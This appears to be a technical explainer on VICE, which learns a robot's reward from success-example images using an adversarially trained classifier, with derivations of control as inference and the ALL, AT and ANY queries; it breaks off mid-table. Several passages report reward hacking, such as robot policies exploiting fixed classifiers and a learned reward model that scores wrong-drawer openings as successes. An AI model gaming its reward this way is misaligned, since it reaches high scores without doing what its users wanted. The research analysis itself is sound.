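# Variational inverse control with events (VICE): learning a reward from success examples with an adversarially trained classifier

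## Specifying a task by examples of success

Variational inverse control with events (VICE) is a reinforcement learning method in which a person specifies a task by giving examples of the finished result, typically photographs, instead of writing a reward function or demonstrating the whole task. Fu, Singh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total score. VICE learns the reward function by training a classifier, here a neural network that sorts inputs into two classes, to distinguish the success examples from the states that the agent reaches by itself. The classifier's output serves as the reward. The "events" in the name are successes,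 which the method treats as random events in a probabilistic model of control.

### Rewards, demonstrations and success examples

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given and offers little guidance on how to write one, though mistakes are easy to make. Fu and colleagues repeat the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

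Rewards are harder to compute from camera images than from a simulator's state. Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster. In a simulator that stores every object's coordinates, one line of code can set the reward to 1 if the mug is within 3 centimetres of its goal and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which is 1 where the task is truly accomplished and 0 elsewhere, is called a sparse success reward. A physical robot has a camera image instead of coordinates, so a program that computes the reward must first find the mug and the coaster in the pixels. The images are 84 by 84 pixels in the experiments in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Engineers have usually added equipment to make the reward easier to compute, such as thermal cameras to track fluids or accelerometers to register that a door has moved. Each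 new task then needs new equipment, and if someone has to build a vision system just to compute the reward, learning straight from images loses most of its appeal.

Rewarding something easier to measure does not solve the problem. Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box, rewarding only the position of its gripper. The gripper moved in a straight line to the right place but did not drape the cloth. A person also cannot judge every state, because one training run produces tens or even hundreds of thousands of them.

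Inverse reinforcement learning, the older alternative, infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. To demonstrate a robot task, somebody has to move the arm by hand or steer it remotely through the whole task, which most people find awkward. The expert must also already know how to do the task, although much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let the machine discover how. A success example carries less information, because it shows the result the person wants but not how to achieve it. This can be an advantage, as in Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task. The shelf had several empty slots, the 80 example images showed books in different ones, and the trained robot usually chose the slot nearest to its arm's starting position.

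Using success examples reduces the effort each example takes, but not necessarily the number of examples needed. Fu and colleagues used 500, 1,000 and 10,000 success examples for their three simulated tasks. Because the examples don't show how to reach the goal, the agent has to find a route through its own exploration.

### States, policies and a line of ten cells

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward $r(s,a)$. Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

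The example used throughout has ten states in a row, numbered 0 to 9. The agent starts in state 0, and the goal is state 4. At each time step the agent moves one state left or right, or stays. If it tries to move off either end, it stays where it is. An episode lasts 20 time steps, counting the first one in state 0, and there is no discounting.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its visitation distribution $\rho(s)$ is the share of time it spends in each state. A policy that walks directly to the goal, state 4, and stays there spends one step in each of states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other 16 steps in state 4. Its $\rho$ is therefore 0.05 for each of the first four states, 0.8 for the goal and 0 for states 5 to 9.

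Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, on which VICE builds, adds a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t E_\pi\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,\big].$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. It is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state and $\log 3\approx 1.1$ per step for one that picks uniformly at random among the example's three moves. On the line, this entropy bonus would outweigh a reward of 1 per step at the goal, so practical versions multiply it by a small weight. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives and allows the objective to be derived from a probabilistic model.

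The last piece of vocabulary is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and their order matters. Let $p$ be the distribution of the success examples on the line, all of them in state 4, and let $q$ be the visitation distribution of the direct policy. Then $D_{KL}(p\|q)=\log(1/0.8)\approx 0.22$, while $D_{KL}(q\|p)$ is infinite, because $q$ puts some weight on states 0 to 3, where $p$ has none.

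### What a classifier estimates

With images nobody can write down $p$ or $q$; there are only samples from each. A classifier gets at their ratio anyway. In logistic classification a network computes a score $f(x)$ for each input and turns it into a probability $D(x)=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ that the input came from the first class, the positives, and not from the second, the negatives. Training adjusts the network to maximise

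$$E_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+E_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the positives and $q$ that of the negatives. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) give a short proof of what the best possible $D$ is in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced the training of one network against another. If the network is flexible enough to choose $D(x)$ separately at each $x$, it only has to maximise $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ there. Setting the derivative $p/D-q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

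$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The best classifier's odds equal the density ratio $p/q$, so its score $f=\log D-\log(1-D)$ equals $\log(p/q)$. The average score over the positives is therefore $D_{KL}(p\|q)$.

This identity is a general statistical tool. Huk, Steel and Dutta (2024) use it in *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* to model how variables depend on one another, and they give the correction for classes of unequal size. With $\nu$ negatives for every positive, the odds equal $p/q$ divided by $\nu$, which shifts the score by a constant $-\log\nu$. Adding a constant to the reward at every step cannot change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can when an episode may end early. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) apply the identity to successful and failed episodes in *Learning Process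 Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, so that the score rewards a robot for visiting states that earlier successful episodes passed through.

On the line, with all positives in state 4 and the direct policy's states as negatives, the best classifier outputs 0 in states 0 to 3 and $1/(1+0.8)\approx 0.56$ in state 4. In states 5 to 9 both densities are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Neither class has any data there, so the network's output doesn't affect the training objective and can be anything.

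### A fixed classifier as the reward

The obvious way to use success examples is to collect some failures too, train a success classifier once, and then keep it fixed while running reinforcement learning with $\log D(s)$ as the reward. Here $D(s)$ is the classifier's probability that state $s$ is a success. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the classifier is certain of success, and it often rises gradually as the agent gets closer, so the agent can learn from partial progress.

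The problem arises in states without labelled data. Suppose a person labels state 4 a success and states 0 to 3 failures, and fits a classifier whose score is a straight line in the state number, $f(s)=4(s-3.5)$. The classifier gets all five labelled states right, with $D(3)=0.12$ and $D(4)=0.88$. But the score keeps rising past the goal, and in state 9 $D$ is within a billionth of 1. Over the 16 steps that remain when it reaches the goal, an agent collects a total reward of −2.03 if it stays there and −0.13 if it walks on to state 9. An algorithm that maximises this reward will therefore train the agent to walk past the goal.

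*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a similar case at Berkeley. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward was the success probability from a fixed classifier. After training, the arm moved in a peculiar way, and the classifier output 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier had not been trained on negatives of that kind. Ruling out such cases in advance would require negatives from every part of the space that the robot might visit, and no one can assemble such a set for camera images.

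Neural networks are especially unreliable on unfamiliar states. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a very common type of network, whose output is piecewise linear in its input, almost always gives confident answers far from its data. A confident answer of "failure" does the agent no harm, but reinforcement learning trains the agent to reach the states that the network confidently labels "success".

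Fu and colleagues compared VICE in simulation with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from a policy that acts at random. In one task, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With the fixed classifier it finished on average 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the goal, depending on the training objective, so it had either made almost no progress or moved away. With VICE it finished about 0.6 metres away. The fixed classifier also failed in a second task, where an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. On the paper's project page, Fu and colleagues note that the policy drove the log-probability reward to its limit in that task without reaching the goal, so the problem was the reward, not weak optimisation. The gap was much smaller in a third task, a maze, where the fixed classifier did reasonably well. A plausible reason is that a random policy explores much of a small maze, whereas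 a randomly moving ant hardly leaves its starting point. If so, poorly chosen negatives account for part of VICE's advantage. But the fixed classifier also failed on physical robots, where Singh and colleagues measured a 0% success rate in ten trials on each of three tasks.

Fixed classifiers are still used. *WoVR+* (2026) keeps one small image classifier per task or stage frozen throughout reinforcement learning, and *PAKT* (2026) gives a robot a reward of 1 whenever a task-specific classifier's output exceeds 0.85, in assembly tasks such as inserting a peg. Large pretrained models are now used in the same way, and the problem remains. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model that judged success without training on the task often gave false positives on a physical robot, and the resulting policy was substantially weaker. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces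 a reward model of the same name, reports that a competing model often gave the maximum score for handling the wrong object.

Robometer had the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to fine-tune a robot policy for opening the middle one of several drawers. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening a wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true success signal raised only the success rate. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. The policy had already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before fine-tuning, and Robometer scored those attempts nearly as high as successes and far above the usual failure, in which little happens. So a fixed reward can also fail in familiar states, whenever it scores one kind of failure higher than the failures that kind can replace.

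### Negatives from the policy's own experience

VICE takes its negatives from the policy, so the person provides only success examples. The agent runs its current policy, the classifier trains to separate the success examples from the states just visited, the policy trains on the new classifier's output, and the cycle repeats, much as in generative adversarial networks. If the arm finds an odd posture that scores 1.0, that posture enters the next batch of negatives and its score drops. In terms of the density ratio, $q$ is now the policy's own visitation distribution $\rho$, so the classifier always has data in the states that the policy visits. For example, if an agent walks on to state 9, $\rho(9)$ rises above zero and the best output there becomes $0/(0+\rho(9))=0$. The negatives therefore no longer have to cover the whole space in advance. However, when the policy reaches the goal, VICE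 labels those real successes as negatives too.

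## Replacing rewards with events in a probabilistic model

In VICE, the classifier's output represents the probability that a desired event happens. Using this probability as a reward requires a model that connects the two. An older model, called control as inference, treats the agent's behaviour as random, conditions on the desired events having happened, and infers which actions the agent probably took. Fu and colleagues adopted this model and changed what the events represent.

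### States, actions and event variables

A graphical model is a set of random variables and the rules for how they depend on each other. At time step $t$, the variables are the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the event variable $e_t$, which is 1 if the desired event happens and 0 otherwise. The current state and action determine both the transition probabilities for the next state and the event probability $p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)$. Actions come from a reference policy, which describes how the agent acts before any conditioning. Fu and colleagues make this policy uniform, so each action has the same probability $C$ (1/3 on the line of ten states).

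To recover ordinary reinforcement learning, set

$$p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)=\exp r(s_t,a_t).$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never exceed 0. If a reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit is enough to meet this requirement, at least with episodes of fixed length. The sparse success reward on the line (1 in state 4, 0 elsewhere) becomes 0 in state 4 and −1 elsewhere. The event then has probability 1 in state 4 and $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ in every other state.

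The exponential looks arbitrary, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the standard tutorial on the subject, concedes. Its justification is what happens after conditioning. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. If the event happens at every step, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau|e_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

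The event probabilities multiply, so the rewards add in the exponent. On the line, walking straight to state 4 and staying there has a total reward of −4, and choosing "stay" in state 0 for all 20 steps has a total reward of −20. The reference policy makes the two equally likely. Given that the event happens at every step, walking to state 4 is $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, times as probable as staying in state 0.

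Levine also gives a version without the limit on rewards. It drops the event variables and assigns each state-action pair an unnormalised weight $\exp r(s,a)$. The calculations are the same, but the weight is no longer a probability.

Levine uses the binary variable to mean that time step $t$ is "optimal", as a way to put a reward into the model. Fu and colleagues instead use it for an event that somebody wants, such as the room being clean, and define the reward as $\log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)$. The agent never has to observe the event. A vacuum-cleaning robot, for example, isn't told when the room is clean and can only estimate the probability from its sensors. The ALL query requires the event at every step, the AT query at one set step, and the ANY query at least once. All three use the same model.

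### Working backwards from success

The policy comes from a calculation that starts at the last step and moves back in time. Define two quantities, called backward messages:

$$\beta(s_t,a_t)=p(e_{t:T}=1|s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta(s_t)=p(e_{t:T}=1|s_t).$$

The first is the probability that the event happens at every step from $t$ to the end, given the current state and action. The second is the same probability given the state alone, so it averages the first over the reference policy:

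$$\beta(s_t)=\sum_a C\,\beta(s_t,a).$$

(With continuous actions an integral replaces the sum.) At the last step, $\beta(s_T,a_T)$ is just the event probability. At any earlier step the event has to happen now and at every later step. Once the current state and action are known, these two things are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

$$\beta(s_t,a_t)=p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)\;E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big].$$

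Now take logarithms. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\beta(s_t,a_t)$ and $V(s_t)=\log\beta(s_t)-\log C$. The two recursions become

$$V(s_t)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s_t,a),\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)=\log E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\exp V(s_{t+1})\big]+r(s_t,a_t)+\log C.$$

The constant $\log C$ is the same at every step and does not affect the policy. These are soft versions of the Bellman equations, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning. In the Bellman equations, $Q$ is the value of taking an action and continuing well afterwards, and $V$ is the value of the best action. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. For two actions worth −1 and −10 it is −0.9999, almost exactly the larger value, and for two actions worth −1 each it is −0.31.

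Bayes' rule then gives the policy. Because the process is Markov, past events carry no information about the current action once the state is known, and

$$p(a_t|s_t,e_{1:T}=1)=\frac{\beta(s_t,a_t)\,C}{\beta(s_t)}=\exp\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big).$$

On the line, the state message at the last step is 1 in state 4 and 0.37 everywhere else. One step earlier, the messages in state 4 are 1 for staying and 0.37 for each move away, which average 0.58. In state 3 they are 0.37 for moving right and 0.14 for each other action, which average 0.21. In state 2 all three are 0.14. Going back one more step, the messages in state 3 are 0.37 × 0.58 = 0.21 for moving right, 0.37 × 0.21 = 0.08 for staying and 0.37 × 0.14 = 0.05 for moving left. Dividing each by their sum gives a policy that moves right with probability 62%, stays with probability 23% and moves left with probability 15%. Multiplying the rewards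 by ten raises the probability of moving right above 99.99%, so the scale of the rewards determines how random the policy is.

This calculation has a long history. According to *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009), Emanuel Todorov was the first to interpret the Bellman equation as message passing, in 2008, for a restricted class of control problems. Kappen and colleagues wrote the whole cost of control in that class as a KL divergence, so that standard approximate inference methods could be applied. One of their examples already specifies a task by its outcome, which is that a tower of four blocks at position 1 ends up as a tower at position 3. They fixed the first and last configurations in the model, put no cost on the steps in between, and computed the probability of each move given both configurations. Taking the most probable move each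 time spread the blocks out until every position held one, then rebuilt the tower at position 3.

Marc Toussaint applied inference of this kind to planning robot movements. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) uses an observed "task variable", similar to the event variable, whose likelihood depends on the cost. Brian Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy, also from 2010, supplied the maximum-entropy objective and a way to handle random transitions.

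### Holding the dynamics to the truth

The equation for $Q$ above causes a problem when transitions are random. The ordinary Bellman equation averages the value of the next state, but this one averages the exponential of that value and then takes the logarithm, so one very good outcome can outweigh several terrible ones. The two calculations give the same result when each action has only one possible outcome.

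The difference arises because conditioning on success changes the distribution of every variable in the model, including the next state. If the agent succeeded, it probably chose good actions and was probably also lucky. Fu and colleagues write that the next-state distribution will "conspire" to make good outcomes likelier. Levine describes the same effect as letting the agent alter the transition probabilities, with a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the true ones. The formula is correct for the problems that Kappen and colleagues study, where the controller does choose the transition probabilities and incurs this penalty, but not for a robot, which cannot choose how a dropped mug lands.

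The remedy is variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is awkward to use with the closest member of a more convenient family. Here the family consists of the trajectory distributions that some policy $\pi$ could produce in the real environment:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

Only $\pi$ can vary. The KL divergence from $q$ to the conditioned distribution $p(\tau|e_{1:T}=1)$ is an average of the difference between their logarithms. Both contain the factors $p(s_1)$ and $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, which cancel. What remains is

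$$-D_{KL}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau|e_{1:T}=1)\big)=\sum_t E_\pi\big[\log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

So the closest policy is the one that maximises expected log event probability plus entropy. This is the maximum-entropy objective $J(\pi)$ with $\log p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)$ as the reward. Solving it backwards in time gives the same soft maximum for $V$ as before, but the other equation becomes

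$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+E_{s_{t+1}}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

with an ordinary average over next states.

The derivation gives the entropy term a weight of 1, but Fu and colleagues set it to 0.1 or 0.01 in the experiments with learned event probabilities. A weight of 0.1 affects the policy in the same way as multiplying the reward by ten. Because the reward is the log of the event probability, this is equivalent to raising every event probability to the tenth power, which turns 0.37 into about 0.00005. The event probabilities in the trained system therefore can't be interpreted as literally as those in the derivation.

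### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action leads to a state where the event has probability 0.37, whose logarithm is −1. The risky action is equally likely to lead to a state where the event is certain or to one where its probability is $\exp(-10)$.

| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of the event | 0.37 | 0.50 |
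| Exact inference: log of the average event probability | −1 | −0.69 |
| Variational objective: average of the log event probability | −1 | −5 |
| How often the exact policy chooses it | 42% | 58% |
| How often the variational policy chooses it | 98% | 2% |

Exact inference favours the risky action, while the variational objective favours the safe one. The value −0.69 is $\log 0.5$, which in Levine's account is also the penalty for replacing a fair coin with one that always gives the good outcome.

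Yet the risky action does make the event more likely. Fu and colleagues state the agent's goal as maximising the probability that one or more events will happen. By that standard, exact inference ranks these two actions correctly, while the variational objective they recommend for random dynamics reverses the order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism of exact inference an artifact. That is fair if −10 measures a real loss, such as a broken arm, because the risky action then loses 5 on average. If only the event matters, it makes almost no difference whether the event's probability in the bad outcome was tiny or merely small.

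The variational score depends heavily on the event probability in the bad outcome. Raising that probability from $\exp(-10)$ to $\exp(-3)$, about 0.05, increases the risky action's overall chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.52, but raises its variational score from −5 to −1.5. If event probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, an action that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time both score minus infinity.

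The ranking also depends on how much information the state includes. If the state omits whatever determines which of the two outcomes occurs, the risky action has an event probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69 under both methods. For a robot that learns from images, the ranking could therefore depend on what the camera captures.

In return, the variational objective is much easier to optimise. An agent can estimate an ordinary average from one sampled next state at a time, without knowing the transition probabilities. It cannot estimate the logarithm of an average this way, because the logarithm of a single sample is on average too low. The objective is also a sum of per-step rewards, so existing algorithms can maximise it once they subtract $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ from the reward.

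The objective also gives a lower bound on the probability that the event happens at every step. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so if a policy's expected total log event probability is −1, the event happens at every step with probability at least e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Training raises this bound, but for the risky action it is far below the true probability.

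Exact inference would not meet the stated aim over several steps either, because its messages assume that later actions come from the reference policy. For example, suppose one action leads to a state where the event has probability 0.6 whatever the agent does next, and another leads to a state where one of three actions gives probability 0.9 and the other two give 0. With a uniform reference policy, the messages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the inferred policy takes the first action twice as often as the second, even though the second action followed by the right choice succeeds 90% of the time.

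To maximise the event probability itself, the backward pass has to take the largest message over actions instead of the average. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, derive this as a separate type of inference. Their objective has a parameter $\lambda$ for attitude to risk:

$$F_\lambda=\frac1\lambda\log\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big].$$

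When $\lambda=1$ and the rewards are log event probabilities, $F_\lambda$ is the logarithm of the highest achievable probability that the event happens at every step. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, $F_\lambda$ approaches the highest achievable expected total reward.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared types of inference on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. An approximation to their objective gave better estimates and better next actions than all the established types of inference when transitions were highly random. Ordinary conditioning on success also led to good actions when transitions were nearly deterministic. They did not test VICE, but the result suggests that the choice between these objectives matters little when actions have predictable results.

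### What the agent does not yet know

Both derivations assume the transition and event probabilities are known, but a learning agent has to learn them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the framework leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with experience. As a result, its "posterior" over actions may not resemble the probability, given the data so far, that an action is the best one.

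The simplest example has $N$ actions and one decision per episode. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try action 2 once, which reveals its reward. Compared with knowing that reward from the start, this plan loses 0 if the reward is 2 and 3 if it is −2, so 1.5 on average.

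Soft Q-learning applies the soft Bellman equations to estimated rewards. It scores action 2 at its expected reward of 0 and chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores. With 101 actions, it would try action 2 in about 0.4% of episodes. Its total loss grows with the number of actions, even at the most favourable setting. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it for an episode. It loses 2 on average, regardless of the number of actions.

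Longer tasks make the problem worse. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) analyses a chain of $L$ states with an unknown reward at the far end, where each step forward carries a small penalty and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning continues or leaves with equal probability at each state, so it needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes to reach the end, or about a million for 20 states. Thompson sampling needs two on average. O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same pattern in grid experiments where only an unbroken run of moves to the right earns a reward. Soft Q-learning failed on large grids with either a table of values or a neural network.

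The objection does not affect the derivations, because they concern a known environment. But it weakens Levine's claim that the framework offers a natural exploration strategy. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the objective has no term for gaining information and the entropy of the actions is its only source of exploration. VICE shares this weakness, since its agent must find its own way to the goal. How much this matters depends on the task. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms from this family perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Exploration is also easier when the event probability rises on the way to the goal.

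Several later papers change the model. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a variable for whether the agent is uncertain, so that the agent explores where its knowledge is poor and relies on its reward estimates elsewhere. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and infers a probability distribution over whole policies.

K-learning, O'Donoghue and colleagues' own fix, stays closest to the original. It scores an action by the logarithm of its average exponentiated value, averaging over the agent's beliefs about the unknown environment. In the example above, action 2 then scores $\log(\tfrac12e^{2}+\tfrac12e^{-2})\approx1.33$, more than action 1's score of 1. For larger problems, the method adds to the reward a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. Averaging exponentiated values also made exact inference favour the risky action, but here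 the optimism is useful because a single try reveals action 2's reward, whereas a new coin flip decides the risky action's outcome every time.

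## Three meanings of success: at every step, at a set time, at least once

The graphical model has one event variable per time step, and the inferred policy depends on which of these variables the calculation conditions on. Conditioning on all of them gives the soft Bellman equations. But someone who wants a mug on a coaster doesn't need it there from the first second. Fu and colleagues let the user choose between the ALL, AT and ANY queries without changing the rest of the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a change like this may require retuning the reward or changing the rules for when an episode ends.

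Below, $p_t$ is short for the event probability $p(e_t=1|s_t,a_t)$.

### Every step, or one set step

The ALL query conditions on the event happening at every step. It suits tasks the agent must sustain, such as balancing on a unicycle or driving without a collision. Its backup equation is the one already derived, $Q(s_t,a_t)=\log p_t+\log E_{s_{t+1}}[\exp V(s_{t+1})]$.

The AT query conditions on the event at a single step $k$, for example when a robot has to be in a certain position at the end of an episode. The event probability now enters only at that step:

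$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}\log E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\exp V(s_{t+1})\big] & t<k\\ \log p_k & t=k.\end{cases}$$

Nothing the agent does after step $k$ matters. On the line of ten states with $k=20$, an agent can wait in state 0 until step 16 and still reach state 4 on time, so a good policy depends on the time step as well as the state.

In the variational version, both queries become maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward $\log p_t$. The agent receives this reward at every step for ALL and only at step $k$ for AT.

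### At least once

The ANY query conditions on the event happening at least once before the episode ends. Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be more broadly useful than AT, because an agent needs to reach most goals only once and the exact time rarely matters.

Its recursion comes from the first time the event occurs, $t^*$. Let $\beta(s_t,a_t)$ now be the probability of at least one event from step $t$ to the end. Either the event happens at step $t$, or it doesn't and the first occurrence comes later. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

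$$\beta(s_t,a_t)=p_t+(1-p_t)\,E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big].$$

At the last step $\beta(s_T,a_T)=p_T$. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\Big(p_t+(1-p_t)\,E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\exp V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

In the ANY equation, $V(s)$ must equal $\log\beta(s)$ exactly, because $\exp V$ appears alongside an actual probability. Leaving the constant $C$ out of $V$ did no harm for ALL, because it only shifted every value by the same amount. For ANY, leaving it out would make $\exp V$ equal 3 in state 4 at the last step on the line.

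Suppose two three-step trajectories have event probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For the first, the ANY probability, that the event happens at least once, is 0.9 at the last step, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 from the second step onward, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.919 over all three steps.

| Query | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| AT, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
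| AT, step 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ANY | 0.919 | 0.875 |

ALL favors the second trajectory and ANY favors the first, but ALL does so much more strongly. If the reference policy makes both trajectories equally likely, conditioning on ALL gives the second a probability of 93%, while conditioning on ANY gives the first only 51%. The effect of ANY is weak because once a trajectory has a good chance of at least one success, further successes can raise that chance only slightly.

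Fu and colleagues argue that a query that fits the user's intention can reduce reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what the user wanted. An example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that dumps dirt and picks it up again. If the event is a clean room, cleaning it again adds nothing under ANY once the first success is certain. But ANY doesn't penalise dumping the dirt afterwards, whereas ALL does.

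When every event probability is 0 or 1, ANY becomes a first-exit problem, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and the episode stops. The recursion gives $\beta=1$ if $p_t=1$, whatever happens next, and the average value of the next state if $p_t=0$. Fu and colleagues give $Q=0$ where the goal is reachable and $Q=-\infty$ where it isn't, compared with values of 1 and 0 in the first-exit problem, and conclude that the policies are the same.

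That is right when moves are predictable and the agent acts optimally later on. But the messages average over the random reference policy. Suppose an agent is in state 3 on the line with two moves left. It can reach the goal by moving right now or by staying and then moving right, so the first-exit values are equal. The messages are 1 for moving right and 1/3 for staying, so the inferred policy moves right 75% of the time.

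### Whether the event has already happened

Under ANY, the best action can depend on the past. Let $F$ be the probability that the event has already happened, given the states and actions so far. The probability of success by the end of the episode is $F+(1-F)\beta(s_t,a_t)$, and conditioning on success gives each action a probability proportional to this sum. If $F=1$, the sum is 1 for every action, so all actions are equally likely. An agent that follows this policy on the line walks to state 4 and then moves at random for the rest of the episode.

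A "seeking" policy sets $F$ to 0 and acts as if the event has not happened yet. Each action's probability is proportional to $\beta(s_t,a_t)$, which requires no record of the past. Suppose $F=0.9$ and two actions have messages of 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.91, so the agent chooses the first action 52% of the time. With the seeking policy, it does so 90% of the time. Most users probably want the seeking policy, since the agent rarely knows for certain that it has succeeded.

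The same distinction affects training. Fu and colleagues use policy gradients, which run the current policy and then make each action more or less likely according to the score of the trajectory it belonged to. For ANY, the score of one sampled trajectory follows the recursion without the average:

$$\hat Q_{t:T}=\log\big(p_t+(1-p_t)\exp\hat Q_{t+1:T}\big).$$

Policy-gradient methods usually credit an action only with rewards that come after it, which makes the estimates less noisy. Under ALL this is exact, because the total is a sum and the earlier terms don't depend on the later action. Under ANY the total is

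$$\hat Q_{1:T}=\log\big(F+(1-F)\exp\hat Q_{t:T}\big),$$

from which the past doesn't drop out. Fu and colleagues say that the future score $\hat Q_{t:T}$ can replace the total under certain assumptions. The replacement is exact when $F=0$, and otherwise it pushes the policy towards seeking. To keep the original objective, a small change in the future score has to count with the weight

$$w_t=\frac{(1-F)\exp\hat Q_{t:T}}{F+(1-F)\exp\hat Q_{t:T}}.$$

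This weight is the probability that the first success came at step $t$ or later, given that there was at least one success. For $F=0.9$ and a future success probability of 0.9, it is 0.09.

Discounting fits into the same recursion. If the episode continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, a later success counts only if the episode lasts that long, so

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\Big(p_t+\gamma(1-p_t)\,E_{s_{t+1}}\big[\exp V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

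A success that is certain to occur $n$ steps from now then scores $n\log\gamma$, or about −0.01 per step for $\gamma=0.99$. Unlike the undiscounted query, this rewards the agent for succeeding sooner.

### A test with hand-written event probabilities

Fu and colleagues compared the queries without a learned classifier by setting the event probabilities to $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated runner has to move to a target position, and in Lobber, a robot arm has to throw a block to a target position. Under the ALL query, the reward is $\log\exp(-d)=-d$, an ordinary penalty on distance. The numbers in brackets give the variation over five trials.

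| Task and measure | Random policy | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, average distance | 8.95 (5.37) | 1.33 (0.16) | 1.35 (0.20) |
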